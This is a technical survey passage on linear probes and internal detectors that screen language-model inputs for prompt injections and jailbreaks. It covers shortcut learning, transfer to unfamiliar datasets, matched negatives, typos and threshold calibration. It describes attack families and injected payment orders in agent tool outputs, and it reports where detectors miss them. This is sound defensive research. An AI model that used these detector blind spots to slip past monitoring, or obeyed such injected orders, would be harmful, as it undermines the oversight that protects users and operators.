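Suppose an operator trains a detector for prompt injections on web pages that contain injections and harmless emails, and each hidden state has only two numbers. The first, $s$, reflects the format. It averages 1 for web pages and −1 for emails, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The second, $m$, reflects whether the text gives the assistant an order. It averages 1 for attacks and −1 for harmless text, with a standard deviation of 1.

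If the two numbers vary independently and follow bell curves, the best linear probe gives each of them the weight

$$w = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are its averages for attacks and harmless examples and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. The format gets a weight of 2/0.0625, or 32, and the order gets a weight of 2. The score is $32s + 2m$, and a positive score means an attack.

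An email with the pancake line in it would typically have $s = -1$ and $m = 1$, for a score of −30. The logistic function turns this into a probability of attack of about one in ten trillion. The probe uses the right signal, but it weights the format sixteen times as heavily. Further tests on attacked web pages and harmless emails would never reveal the problem.

The fix in this example is to add harmless web pages and attacked emails until each format makes up the same share of both groups. The format feature then has the same average for attacks and harmless text, so its weight falls to zero. Real data is harder to fix, because prompts from different sources also differ in length, grammar, punctuation and topic, and nobody can list all the differences in advance.

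### Swapping the harm out of harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes for harmful requests rely on shortcuts. Their probes were support vector machines, which place the boundary between two groups as far as possible from both. They trained these on the last token's hidden state at the final layer of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions.

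The probes were more than 98% accurate for every model on held-out prompts from the same collections. The researchers then tried the probes on three unfamiliar collections: Dolly, which contains harmless prompts, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain harmful requests. The table shows the results for three of the models.

| Model | Malicious training set | Familiar data, correct | Dolly, passed as harmless | HarmBench, caught | AdvBench, caught |
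|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

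No probe caught more than 44% of either harmful collection, and larger models did no better than small ones.

The familiar data was very easy to classify. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. Even probes on the first layer, where the model has done almost none of its processing, scored 94% to 98%. Near-perfect accuracy on this data is therefore no evidence that a probe uses the model's representation of the request's meaning. Wang and colleagues report naive Bayes results only for familiar data, so it is unclear whether that classifier would fail as badly as the probes on unfamiliar data.

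In the most informative test, GPT-4o rewrote each harmful prompt with the same grammar and length but harmless content. A question about making a bomb, for example, became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts classified only 8% to 37% of the rewrites as harmless, so they were evidently responding to features that the rewrites shared with the originals. Some of these features may be vocabulary, since the researchers asked GPT-4o for substitutes that look or sound like the words they replace.

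Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o paraphrase the twins, and the probes classified 83% to 100% of the paraphrases as harmless. They take this as proof that the probes had learned the phrasing of the malicious prompts. The result is weaker evidence than that, because the same kind of probe classifies most unfamiliar text as harmless, including most of AdvBench. Paraphrasing the harmful originals too would have shown whether the probes could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

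### How far the choice of training pairs explains the collapse

A probe that catches 0.4% of harmful requests does worse than chance if it flags a larger share of harmless ones. When ForbiddenQuestions was the malicious set in training, the probes on six of the seven models flagged a smaller share of the harmful requests in HarmBench than of the harmless prompts in Dolly. Something in the training data must have made harmful requests look especially safe to the probes.

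Grammar is a plausible explanation. Alpaca consists largely of commands and the two malicious sets largely of questions, so a probe could do well by classifying questions as harmful. AdvBench consists of commands, such as one to suggest ways of obtaining firearms illegally, so that probe would classify them as harmless, as with the pancake email in the invented example. The researchers had two collections of harmless questions but used only Alpaca in this experiment. Pairing the malicious questions with harmless questions would have been a fairer test.

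Doda's last-token probes, also trained on other data, did far better on the same two collections, catching over 99% of AdvBench and at least 96% of HarmBench. But they also flagged 23% to 36% of XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, so they may have been using trigger words. Wang and colleagues report 40% to 80% for their probes. The near-zero detection rates were therefore avoidable, and probably resulted largely from training on a single source for each label, with at most 500 prompts from each. The twin test is better evidence of a general problem.

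When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, however, the models classified at least 96.5% of each collection correctly. The information is therefore available somewhere in the model, though it may not be in the last token's hidden state until someone asks whether the prompt is safe.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Training on more sources should help, and *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested how much. The training data combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and injections in emails, tables, code and tool outputs.

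The usual way to test a probe on such a mixture is cross-validation. The researcher divides all the prompts at random into five parts, trains the probe on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. Prompts from every dataset then appear in both training and test. Leave-one-dataset-out testing instead trains the probe on all the datasets except one and tests it on that one, once for each dataset. Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one, which left 17 rounds.

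| Model | Cross-validation AUROC | Leave-one-dataset-out AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

At 0.996, the ranking is wrong in 1 pair in 250. At 0.912, it is wrong in about 1 pair in 11.

Part of this drop may come from how it was calculated. Fomin pools the scores of 17 separately trained probes into one ranking, and a score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing for each probe. An operator would run only one probe, so this problem wouldn't arise. But accuracy on single datasets, which doesn't depend on pooling, fell too. Six of the datasets come with official test sets, so for these the table compares a probe trained on the same source with one that wasn't, though the two columns use different samples of each dataset.

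| Left-out dataset | Accuracy with the source in training | Accuracy with the source left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (ordinary business email) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (overridden instructions) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

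The Enron result closely resembles the invented example. Without the Enron emails, most emails in the training data contain injections, and the probe flags 17% of ordinary business emails, compared with under 1% when Enron is included. The probe trained with Enron may well have learned to treat emails as suspicious unless they look like Enron's.

Detection rates can differ widely between datasets of the same kind, and an average doesn't show this. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench when each was left out of the training data. It caught 99% of InjecAgent, which places injections in the output of tools, whereas a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of it. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama, 29% or 65% of InjecAgent was caught, depending on the layer. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on another, even against the same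 attacks.

### Trying to remove the dataset's signature

Eleven of the 17 datasets carry only one label, so a probe can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. To test how easy that is, Fomin trained a classifier to identify a prompt's dataset. It was right 89% of the time using hidden states and 96.6% using the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active. Random guessing among 18 datasets would be right about 6% of the time.

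That makes the shortcut available, but it doesn't establish that the probe takes it. To find out, Fomin measured how much each feature's weight depends on a single dataset. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on everything and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight after leaving out dataset $i$, the retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

When the Jayavibhav dataset was removed from the training data, one feature that fired much more often on malicious prompts kept only 3% of its weight. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama, 14 lost more than half their weight.

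However, removing all the features below that cutoff changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features took over their role. The unstable features are therefore a symptom, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap.

Fomin then tried seven remedies, mostly standard ways of helping a classifier work on unfamiliar sources. The table shows how each changed average accuracy on left-out datasets. Only the last remedy used Gemma.

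| Remedy | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Penalising features that let a second network identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Deleting the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving less weight to prompts from large datasets | −1.0 |
| The same, more gently | −0.5 |
| Balancing the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Setting unstable autoencoder features to zero | +0.7 |

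Deleting the directions that identify a dataset raised accuracy by 21 points on LLMail, a collection of injections in emails, but cut it by 34 points on InjecAgent. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset evidently overlap with those that reveal an attack, probably because an injection in a tool's output is often recognisable partly by its format. An automatic method cannot separate the accidental parts of that format from the parts that indicate an attack.

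A simpler detector didn't solve the problem either. Fomin scored prompts without learned weights, using their Mahalanobis distance to the average malicious and average harmless hidden states. This detector averaged 76% accuracy on left-out datasets, compared with 82% for the probe, and caught 34% of LLMail, compared with the probe's 71%. It did better than the probe on nine of the 17 datasets. The largest gain was on Enron, where it flagged 7% of the emails and the probe flagged 17%.

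### Transfer between families of attack

A new dataset may still contain familiar kinds of attack, so Fomin made the test harder by leaving whole categories out of training. With both AdvBench and HarmBench left out, accuracy on the two together fell from 71% to 45%. For jailbreaks and for injections in outside text, leaving out the rest of the category lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the probe can't have been learning much from the other datasets of the same kind.

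Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, studied transfer between jailbreak methods. They applied 35 methods to 300 harmful requests, giving 10,800 attempts, and used an automatic grader to decide which ones got a harmful answer from each of five models. They trained probes to predict success from the prompt's last hidden state, averaged over layers. This differs from detecting attacks, because every prompt in the data is an attack and only some work.

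When the test included the same methods as training, accuracy was above 80% on three models and at least 70% on the other two. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of training in turn. Mean accuracy on the left-out methods was usually below 70%, and accuracy on many individual methods was below the 50% expected from guessing. The mean for linear probes ranged from about 40% on Qwen2.5-7B to about 80% on Ministral-8B, which has had little safety training. Small neural networks did no better overall on the left-out methods.

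Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt. They may be right, but the probes could also have learned to recognise which methods tend to succeed. On the Mistral model, the median method worked 26% of the time and the best one over 90%, so the method alone would predict success fairly well. A probe that relied on recognising methods would have no basis for predicting whether an unfamiliar one would succeed. Low accuracy can also come from either poor ranking or a badly placed threshold, and an AUROC for each left-out method would have distinguished the two.

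ALERT and MTK, described earlier, catch many jailbreaks without being trained on any, so some transfer between jailbreak families seems possible. But their designers had looked at jailbreaks when choosing which internal signals the detectors would read, so these results may not hold for new jailbreak methods.

### When the conversation gives the answer away

Leaving out a dataset doesn't help if all the datasets share the same shortcut. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found such a case in agents, models that carry out tasks by calling tools. They collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open models in AgentDojo, a simulation of banking, office, Slack and travel applications.

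Usually, a positive example is the moment just after the agent reads a tool output containing an injection, and the negatives are all other moments in the same attacked runs. Positives and negatives therefore also differ in when they occur and in how much text the agent has just read.

One study tested how much position in the conversation and text length matter by training a classifier on them alone, without any information from the model. The classifier used four numbers describing position, such as the number of messages so far, and three text lengths. Its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in applications that were also in the training data and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. Probes on hidden states got 0.97 to 1.00. Position alone gave 0.80 to 0.86.

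Both detectors score well in the usual tests, but their scores fell when Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same moment in a run without the injection. The AUROC of the seven numbers fell to between 0.65 and 0.75, and that of the standard probes fell to a median of 0.87 in familiar applications. The probes therefore do detect part of the injection, though much less of it than their usual scores indicate.

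### Matched negatives

A matched negative is a harmless training example that is otherwise like an attack. For the rude parrot scene, it could be a request for a scene where a polite parrot compliments its owner, and for the pancake email, an email whose sender is sharing a recipe.

Kale and Vishwanath built their training data from AgentDojo tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the file with the bill also contains an injected block, written as if by the user, that orders a different payment. The *clean twin* is the same moment with only the bill in the file. The *look-alike* keeps the block but replaces the order with a notice that a meeting has moved. They added both to the training data, along with the other moments of the clean runs. They also added a *plain-text attack*, which is the order without the block, to keep the formatting from revealing the label.

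The table shows the median share of inputs flagged across six models, when the probe flags anything to which it gives a more than 50% probability of being an attack. Neither probe's training data included harmless instructions of the kind in the third row, such as a line asking a human reader to bring a laptop to a workshop.

| What the agent has just read | Standard probe, familiar applications | With matched negatives, familiar | Standard probe, new applications | With matched negatives, new |
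|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin (harmless) | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike (harmless) | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Instruction to a person (harmless) | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

In familiar applications this is a large improvement, with almost no loss in detection. Most of it comes from the new data. The new probe also uses a slightly different classifier, but that classifier trained on the old data still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes. The new data added roughly 2,000 to 2,500 examples per model to the existing 17,000 to 24,000 or so.

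Each kind of negative example removes a different shortcut. Adding only the twins cut flags on twins from 57% to 22%, but flags on look-alikes only from 96% to 89%. Adding only the look-alikes cut flags on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but flags on twins only from 57% to 37%. Replacing the twins with the same number of harmless moments from other points in the conversation cut flags on twins only to 45%, so the twins' effect comes from the matching as well as the extra data.

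On new applications, however, the probe missed 42% of plain-text attacks, though false alarms stayed low. One reason is that all its scores were lower there, which made a fixed threshold too strict. It still ranked plain-text attacks above their clean twins better than the standard probe did, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78. Results also depended heavily on the model. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, the probe caught 96% of formatted attacks on Qwen3-8B and 31% on Qwen3.5-9B. Training on three applications instead of two barely helped.

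The harmless look-alikes in the training data all used one attack format, and they only partly corrected the probe's reliance on formatting in other formats. When the researchers put harmless notices into two formats that the probe had seen only in attacks, it flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 92% for the same probe trained without look-alikes. An operator would therefore want look-alikes in every known format.

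Much of the problem is not visible at a strict threshold. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of the training applications' normal tool outputs, the new probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in familiar applications, and the same classifier trained without matched negatives caught 91%. Matched negatives still mattered for harmless text that resembles an attack, which the new probe flagged 2% of the time and the classifier trained without them flagged 44% of the time.

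This task may not need hidden states. A filter that weighs the words of the latest tool output was trained on the same matched data as the probe. In new applications, it separated formatted attacks from their clean twins with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with the probe's 0.92. It did worse than the probe on plain-text attacks, at 0.78 against 0.85, and flagged none of them at the default threshold. AgentDojo's formatted attacks are easy to recognise by their wording. The benchmark also reuses a single attacker's bank account or email address within each application, which could help any detector in familiar applications.

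### Ordinary typing errors

Users also change the input by accident. *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, the security company Zenity Labs' own summary of the typo study by David and colleagues, gives examples such as "passwird" for "password" and a full stop in place of a question mark. Such errors cut the last-token probe's TPR at a 1% FPR from 97.4% to 85.4%, but its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925.

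Both numbers are right, because the AUROC averages the TPR over every FPR from 0% to 100%, while an operator who can tolerate 1% false alarms uses only FPRs from 0% to 1%. A 12-point drop in TPR across that smaller range lowers the AUROC by about 0.0012, so anyone who watched only the AUROC would have missed the rise in undetected attacks from 2.6% to 14.6%.

Moving the threshold doesn't recover the loss, because the scores of mistyped attacks now overlap more with those of mistyped harmless prompts. To catch 96.7% of the mistyped attacks, the probe had to flag 5% of the harmless prompts.

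Where an error falls affects the hidden state more than how severe it looks. On Llama-3.1-8B, changing a letter ten tokens before the end rotated the last token's hidden state by about 5°, whereas replacing a final question mark with a slash rotated it by 26°. Two unrelated prompts differ by about 35° on average. Yet typos rarely changed how the models interpreted a prompt. According to a judge model, the interpretation was the same in 94.6% of pairs, even though every second word had a typo in half the pairs.

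David and colleagues tried adding typing errors to the training data, in addition to the pooling and fixed suffix covered in the previous section. The true positive rate on mistyped prompts rose to 93.8%, recovering about 70% of the drop that typing errors had caused, and it did not fall on clean prompts. However, the training and test data contained the same few kinds of error, and users make other kinds.

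Unfamiliar data hurt the probes much more than typos did. When the researchers left one dataset at a time out of training, the AUROC on clean prompts fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 for the five kinds of probe they tested. On the seven datasets that contain both labels, the last-token probe's TPR at a 1% FPR averaged just 39%, also on clean prompts.

### Asking the model to classify first

If a model can classify a prompt correctly when asked, a probe might do better by reading the hidden state just after that question. David and Fomin apply this idea by adding a suffix to the prompt. Their AUROC gains of up to 3.8 points all come from leave-one-dataset-out tests on 13 datasets, nine of which contain attacks. The suffix that names the classes "malicious" and "benign" helped most where the probe had been weakest. On Llama, it raised the AUROC for HarmBench from 0.81 to 0.91, while the AUROC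 for AdvBench was already 0.98 without it.

The results were still poor at a strict threshold. The table shows the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, averaged over the nine attack datasets, each left out of training in turn.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 30.9% | 30.2% | 17.8% |
| Suffix that names the classes | 50.5% | 34.7% | 42.0% |
| Lowest and highest dataset, with the suffix | 30.5% and 94.4% | 0.5% and 77.3% | 3.8% and 83.7% |

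The suffix adds little overhead and is worth using on Llama and Gemma, but the probe still misses about half of the attacks or more. On Qwen, the probe misses nearly all of the password-extraction attempts in Mosscap, and it misses more of them with the suffix than without it.

David and Fomin offer a partial explanation for Gemma's gain. For each source of attacks, they computed the direction from the average harmless hidden state to the average malicious one. Adding a classification suffix raised the average cosine similarity between these directions from 0.18 to 0.90, so a direction learned from some sources also separated harmless from malicious inputs in the others. On Llama and Qwen, the directions transferred well even without the suffix, which makes Llama's gain harder to explain.

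A neutral suffix that only asks the model to read carefully had almost no effect on Llama's mean AUROC, but it raised AUROC on HarmBench from 0.81 to 0.88 and lowered it on Mosscap from 0.83 to 0.63. All the prompts were single chat messages, so it is unclear whether suffixes would help with injections in documents or tool outputs.

### Splitting the data and choosing controls

No published method detects manipulated inputs as well on unfamiliar data as on familiar data, so an operator has to measure the difference. The following procedure combines the most useful tests.

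1. **Define a positive in writing.** Kale and Vishwanath count text as an injection only if it asks the agent for something other than what the user requested. Under this rule, a line telling colleagues to bring a laptop is a negative, however much it reads like an order.
2. **Get both labels from every source.** If a collection of emails is entirely harmless, put injections into some of them. If a collection is entirely malicious, write a harmless twin for a sample of its prompts, and include look-alikes in every attack format.
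3. **Keep relatives together.** A request, its twin and all its jailbroken versions belong on the same side of the split. Remove duplicates across datasets as well. Fomin found that about a tenth of the benchmark consisted of exact copies shared between harmless collections.
4. **Test at three distances.** Use held-out prompts from familiar sources, then each dataset left out in turn, then each attack family or application left out. If the product accepts long documents, add a set of those, since the Gemini probes showed how badly short training examples can prepare a detector for them.
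5. **Choose the layer and the pooling rule inside the training data.** Fomin picked the layer for each model by its accuracy on the left-out datasets, which probably makes even those results a little optimistic.
6. **Run baselines that never touch the model.** Train one classifier on lengths and positions and another on word counts. If either comes close to the probe, the test is too easy to say what the probe detects.
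7. **Test on matched cases that the probe hasn't seen.** Report separately how often it flags clean twins, look-alikes and dangerous-sounding harmless prompts, and how often it catches attacks stripped of their usual formatting. Write new look-alikes for the test instead of reusing the training ones.
8. **Add typing errors to attacks and harmless prompts alike,** both near the end and throughout, and measure the TPR at the FPR the product can afford.
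9. **Report every dataset, including the worst.** A mean of 50% could describe a detector that catches half of everything or one that is blind to half the attack types, and an attacker would soon find the second kind's blind spots.
10. **Keep one source locked away until the end.** Adding a badly handled dataset to the training data will usually repair its score, but after that it can no longer stand in for the unfamiliar inputs that users and attackers will send.

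## Setting the threshold and paying for false alarms

Operators usually choose a detector's threshold by deciding what share of harmless prompts they are willing to flag, then finding the score that flags that share.

### A quantile of harmless scores

The operator runs the detector on a calibration set of harmless prompts and sorts the scores. For a false positive rate of 5%, the threshold is the score that 5% of these prompts exceed. Tehabsim and colleagues write it as

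$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big)$$

where $s(x)$ is the score of prompt $x$, $C$ is the calibration set, $\alpha$ is the target FPR, and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the quantile that leaves a share $\alpha$ of the scores above it. The calculation uses no attacks, so the operator doesn't have to guess which ones will come.

With 200 calibration prompts and a 5% target, ten prompts score above the threshold. With a 1% target only two do, so one or two odd prompts can move the threshold a long way. Sampling luck alone could then leave the true FPR anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%. With 1,000 calibration prompts the range narrows to roughly 0.5% to 1.8%, and with 10,000 to roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. (These are 95% ranges, and they assume that the calibration prompts are a random sample of the traffic that the detector will screen.)

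Calibration prompts from real users may also include unlabelled attacks. If 0.5% of the calibration prompts are attacks with very high scores, a threshold that flags 1% of the set flags only about 0.5% of the harmless prompts. Users would see fewer false alarms than planned, but the detector would miss more attacks.

### A hundred attacks in a million prompts

In the tests described below, the best internal detector caught about 42% of attacks with its threshold set for a 1% false positive rate. Suppose an operator runs such a detector on a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks. It catches about 42 attacks and misses about 58. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless prompts, which is 9,999 false alarms.

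If $\pi$ is the share of attacks in the traffic, the precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) is

$$P = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

The precision here is 0.42%, meaning one in every 239 flagged prompts is an attack. The table shows results for the same detector, varying only how common attacks are.

| Attacks in a million prompts | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
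|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 42,000 | 9,000 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 4,200 | 9,900 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 420 | 9,990 | 4% |
| 100 | 42 | 9,999 | 0.4% |

Many published tests use about as many attacks as harmless prompts, so their precision and F1 scores apply to traffic with an even higher share of attacks than the first row. At one minute per flagged prompt, a person would need about 167 hours to find the 42 attacks in the last row.

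A better TPR barely helps when attacks are this rare. Catching all 100 attacks would raise the precision only to 1%. For half of the flagged prompts to be attacks, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.0042%, or one harmless prompt in 24,000, while the TPR stayed the same. To be 95% confident that the FPR is that low, an operator would have to test about 71,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

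### Curated prompts and real users

A threshold set at a quantile of the calibration scores gives the intended false-alarm rate only if future prompts resemble the calibration set. Tehabsim and colleagues tested the case where the prompts come from a different source.

They ran four internal detectors: MTK, which ranks reference prompts by distance; GradSafe, which compares gradients; HiddenDetect, which detects signs of refusal; and a linear probe. The baseline, windowed perplexity, uses only the text. They set each threshold for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot. The table shows the share of those 500 prompts that were flagged.

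| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain false-alarm rates up to about 9%. Most of the measured rates are higher, and MTK's are 2.3 to 5.4 times the target. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, the rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. Removing the WildChat prompts that contained obvious jailbreak wording changed little.

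For MTK and the probe, thresholds set on Dolly caused more false alarms on other data partly because Dolly also supplied some of their harmless reference examples. Tehabsim and colleagues kept the exact prompts apart, but new Dolly prompts still scored as unusually safe, which made the threshold too low for other prompts. The size of the calibration set doesn't explain the problem, because MTK thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat produced fewer false alarms. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not perfectly. An operator should therefore calibrate on recent traffic from the product itself, and recalibrate when the users or features change.

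Recalibration has a price. The table shows the mean detection rate over the twelve attack families with each threshold.

| Detector | Threshold from | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Dolly | 95.4% | 88.0% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Linear probe | ToxicChat | 70.5% | 68.3% | 50.6% | 40.3% |
| GradSafe | Dolly | 77.5% | 85.6% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| GradSafe | ToxicChat | 69.7% | 64.6% | 35.0% | 41.0% |

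Much of the apparent detection had depended on flagging too many real users, and the same was true of MTK on Llama-2. It caught 39 of 42 GCG attacks (93%) with the Dolly threshold, close to the 95% its designers reported, but only 18 (43%) with the ToxicChat threshold. MTK's designers describe calibrating on real users' prompts too, but their released code omits that step, so it is unclear how they got 95%.

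### High AUROC, few detections

MTK ranks attacks well on all four models, but after recalibration it missed some attack families almost completely, and the families it missed differed between models. The table gives the AUROC and the TPR at the 5% threshold for four of the twelve families.

| Attack family | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (suffixes) | 0.94 / 11% | 0.92 / 0.2% | 0.98 / 100% | 0.85 / 3% |
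| Zulu (translation) | 0.90 / 3% | 0.98 / 75% | 0.96 / 69% | 0.87 / 11% |
| AutoDAN (readable templates) | 0.97 / 94% | 0.98 / 96% | 0.93 / 11% | 0.96 / 74% |
| DrAttack (requests split into parts) | 0.92 / 58% | 0.96 / 86% | 0.93 / 12% | 0.96 / 79% |

In a hypothetical example, two detectors give the same scores to twenty harmless prompts (1 through 18, then 40 and 50) but different scores to five attacks.

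| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack scores | 25, 26, 27, 28, 29 | 10.5, 60, 61, 62, 63 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Caught at a 5% FPR (threshold 40) | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Caught at a 10% FPR (threshold 18) | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

With detector A, each attack scores higher than 18 of the 20 harmless prompts, so the AUROC is 0.90. But the other two harmless prompts score above every attack, and a 5% FPR allows only one false alarm, so detector A catches no attacks at that rate. Detector B has the same AUROC but is far more useful, because it ranks one attack badly and the rest above every harmless prompt. A detector could even have an AUROC of 0.99 and catch nothing at a 1% FPR, if every attack scored just below the top 1% of harmless prompts.

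MTK's results for SAA on Llama-2 closely resemble detector A's. MTK caught 11% of the attacks at a measured FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. If attack and harmless scores both followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.94 would correspond to a TPR of about 72% at a 5% FPR. The SAA scores instead fell in a narrow band just below the threshold.

The released SAA prompts all contain the same request and differ mainly in their suffixes, which might explain the narrow band. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore put 850 different harmful requests into the same attack format. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. Removing the suffix raised detection to 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, but only to 6.7% on Vicuna.

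Other misses come from bad ranking, where the detector's scores don't separate attacks from benign inputs well. On Llama-3, the linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.59 against SAA, and HiddenDetect did even worse, so no threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate would have helped. An operator can tell the two problems apart by plotting TPR against FPR around the intended threshold for each attack family. If TPR rises steeply just to the right of the threshold, accepting a few more false alarms would catch many more attacks, but a small change in traffic could undo that gain.

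### Detection at a 1% false positive rate

A 5% target allows one harmless prompt in twenty to be flagged, which would be intolerable in most products, so the results at a 1% target matter more. Each cell in the table gives the mean TPR over the twelve families, first at the 1% target and then at 5%. All the thresholds come from ToxicChat.

| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
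|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% / 57.0% | 17.4% / 74.2% | 16.0% / 60.8% | 36.9% / 55.4% |
| GradSafe | 22.0% / 69.7% | 20.0% / 64.6% | 17.8% / 35.0% | 21.3% / 41.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% / 48.8% | 1.2% / 8.5% | 0.8% / 9.4% | 26.8% / 52.9% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% / 70.5% | 41.6% / 68.3% | 28.6% / 50.6% | 18.8% / 40.3% |
| Windowed perplexity | 17.1% / 25.2% | 16.0% / 23.3% | 12.3% / 21.3% | 8.5% / 12.1% |

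No internal detector averaged above 41.6%. The simple linear probe did best on three models, although MTK had a higher mean AUROC on two of them. On Llama-2, windowed perplexity caught more attacks than MTK at the 1% target, even though it ranked them far worse overall.

Perplexity did this by catching a few attack families completely and most others hardly at all. It caught every SAA attack on three models and a quarter of them on Vicuna. At the 1% false-alarm target, the internal detectors caught almost no SAA attacks, and the best result was GradSafe's 9.8% on Vicuna. Running perplexity beside an internal detector would therefore catch many SAA attacks that the internal detector misses. But their combined false-alarm rate could reach 2%, so an operator with a 1% limit would have to set a stricter threshold for each detector.

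The numbers in this table are rough. One per cent of the 500 harmless test prompts is only five prompts, and the measured FPR at the 1% target ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%. MTK's best result, on Vicuna, was measured at an FPR of 2.0%. The means also give every family the same weight, including one with only 19 prompts.

### Adding examples of an attack

An operator who discovers a missed attack will want to add examples of it to the detector's reference set. Tehabsim and colleagues tried this with MTK and SAA. They replaced 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with SAA-like examples that weren't in the test, rebuilt the detector and recalibrated the threshold to a 5% FPR. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. Each cell shows the TPR on SAA, then the mean TPR on the other eleven families, averaged over three reference sets.

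| Reference set | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4% / 61% | 0.2% / 79% | 44% / 47% | 1% / 56% |
| Ordinary harmful prompts added | 0% / 56% | 0.2% / 79% | 36% / 42% | 1% / 56% |
| SAA-like examples added | 71% / 56% | 100% / 73% | 32% / 10% | 100% / 49% |

On three models, the SAA examples raised detection from almost none to good or perfect. On Llama-3 and Vicuna, detection of the other families fell by 6 to 7 percentage points, a loss that many operators would accept. On Llama-2 it fell by 5 points, but it fell about as much in the control, so the SAA examples may not be the cause.

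On Mistral, detection of SAA fell after the patch, and detection of all other attacks fell from 47% to 10%. It is unclear why. New reference prompts change the scores of both harmless prompts and attacks, and therefore the threshold, so the effect on any one family of attacks is hard to predict. After such a patch, an operator needs to retest every known attack, not just the new one.

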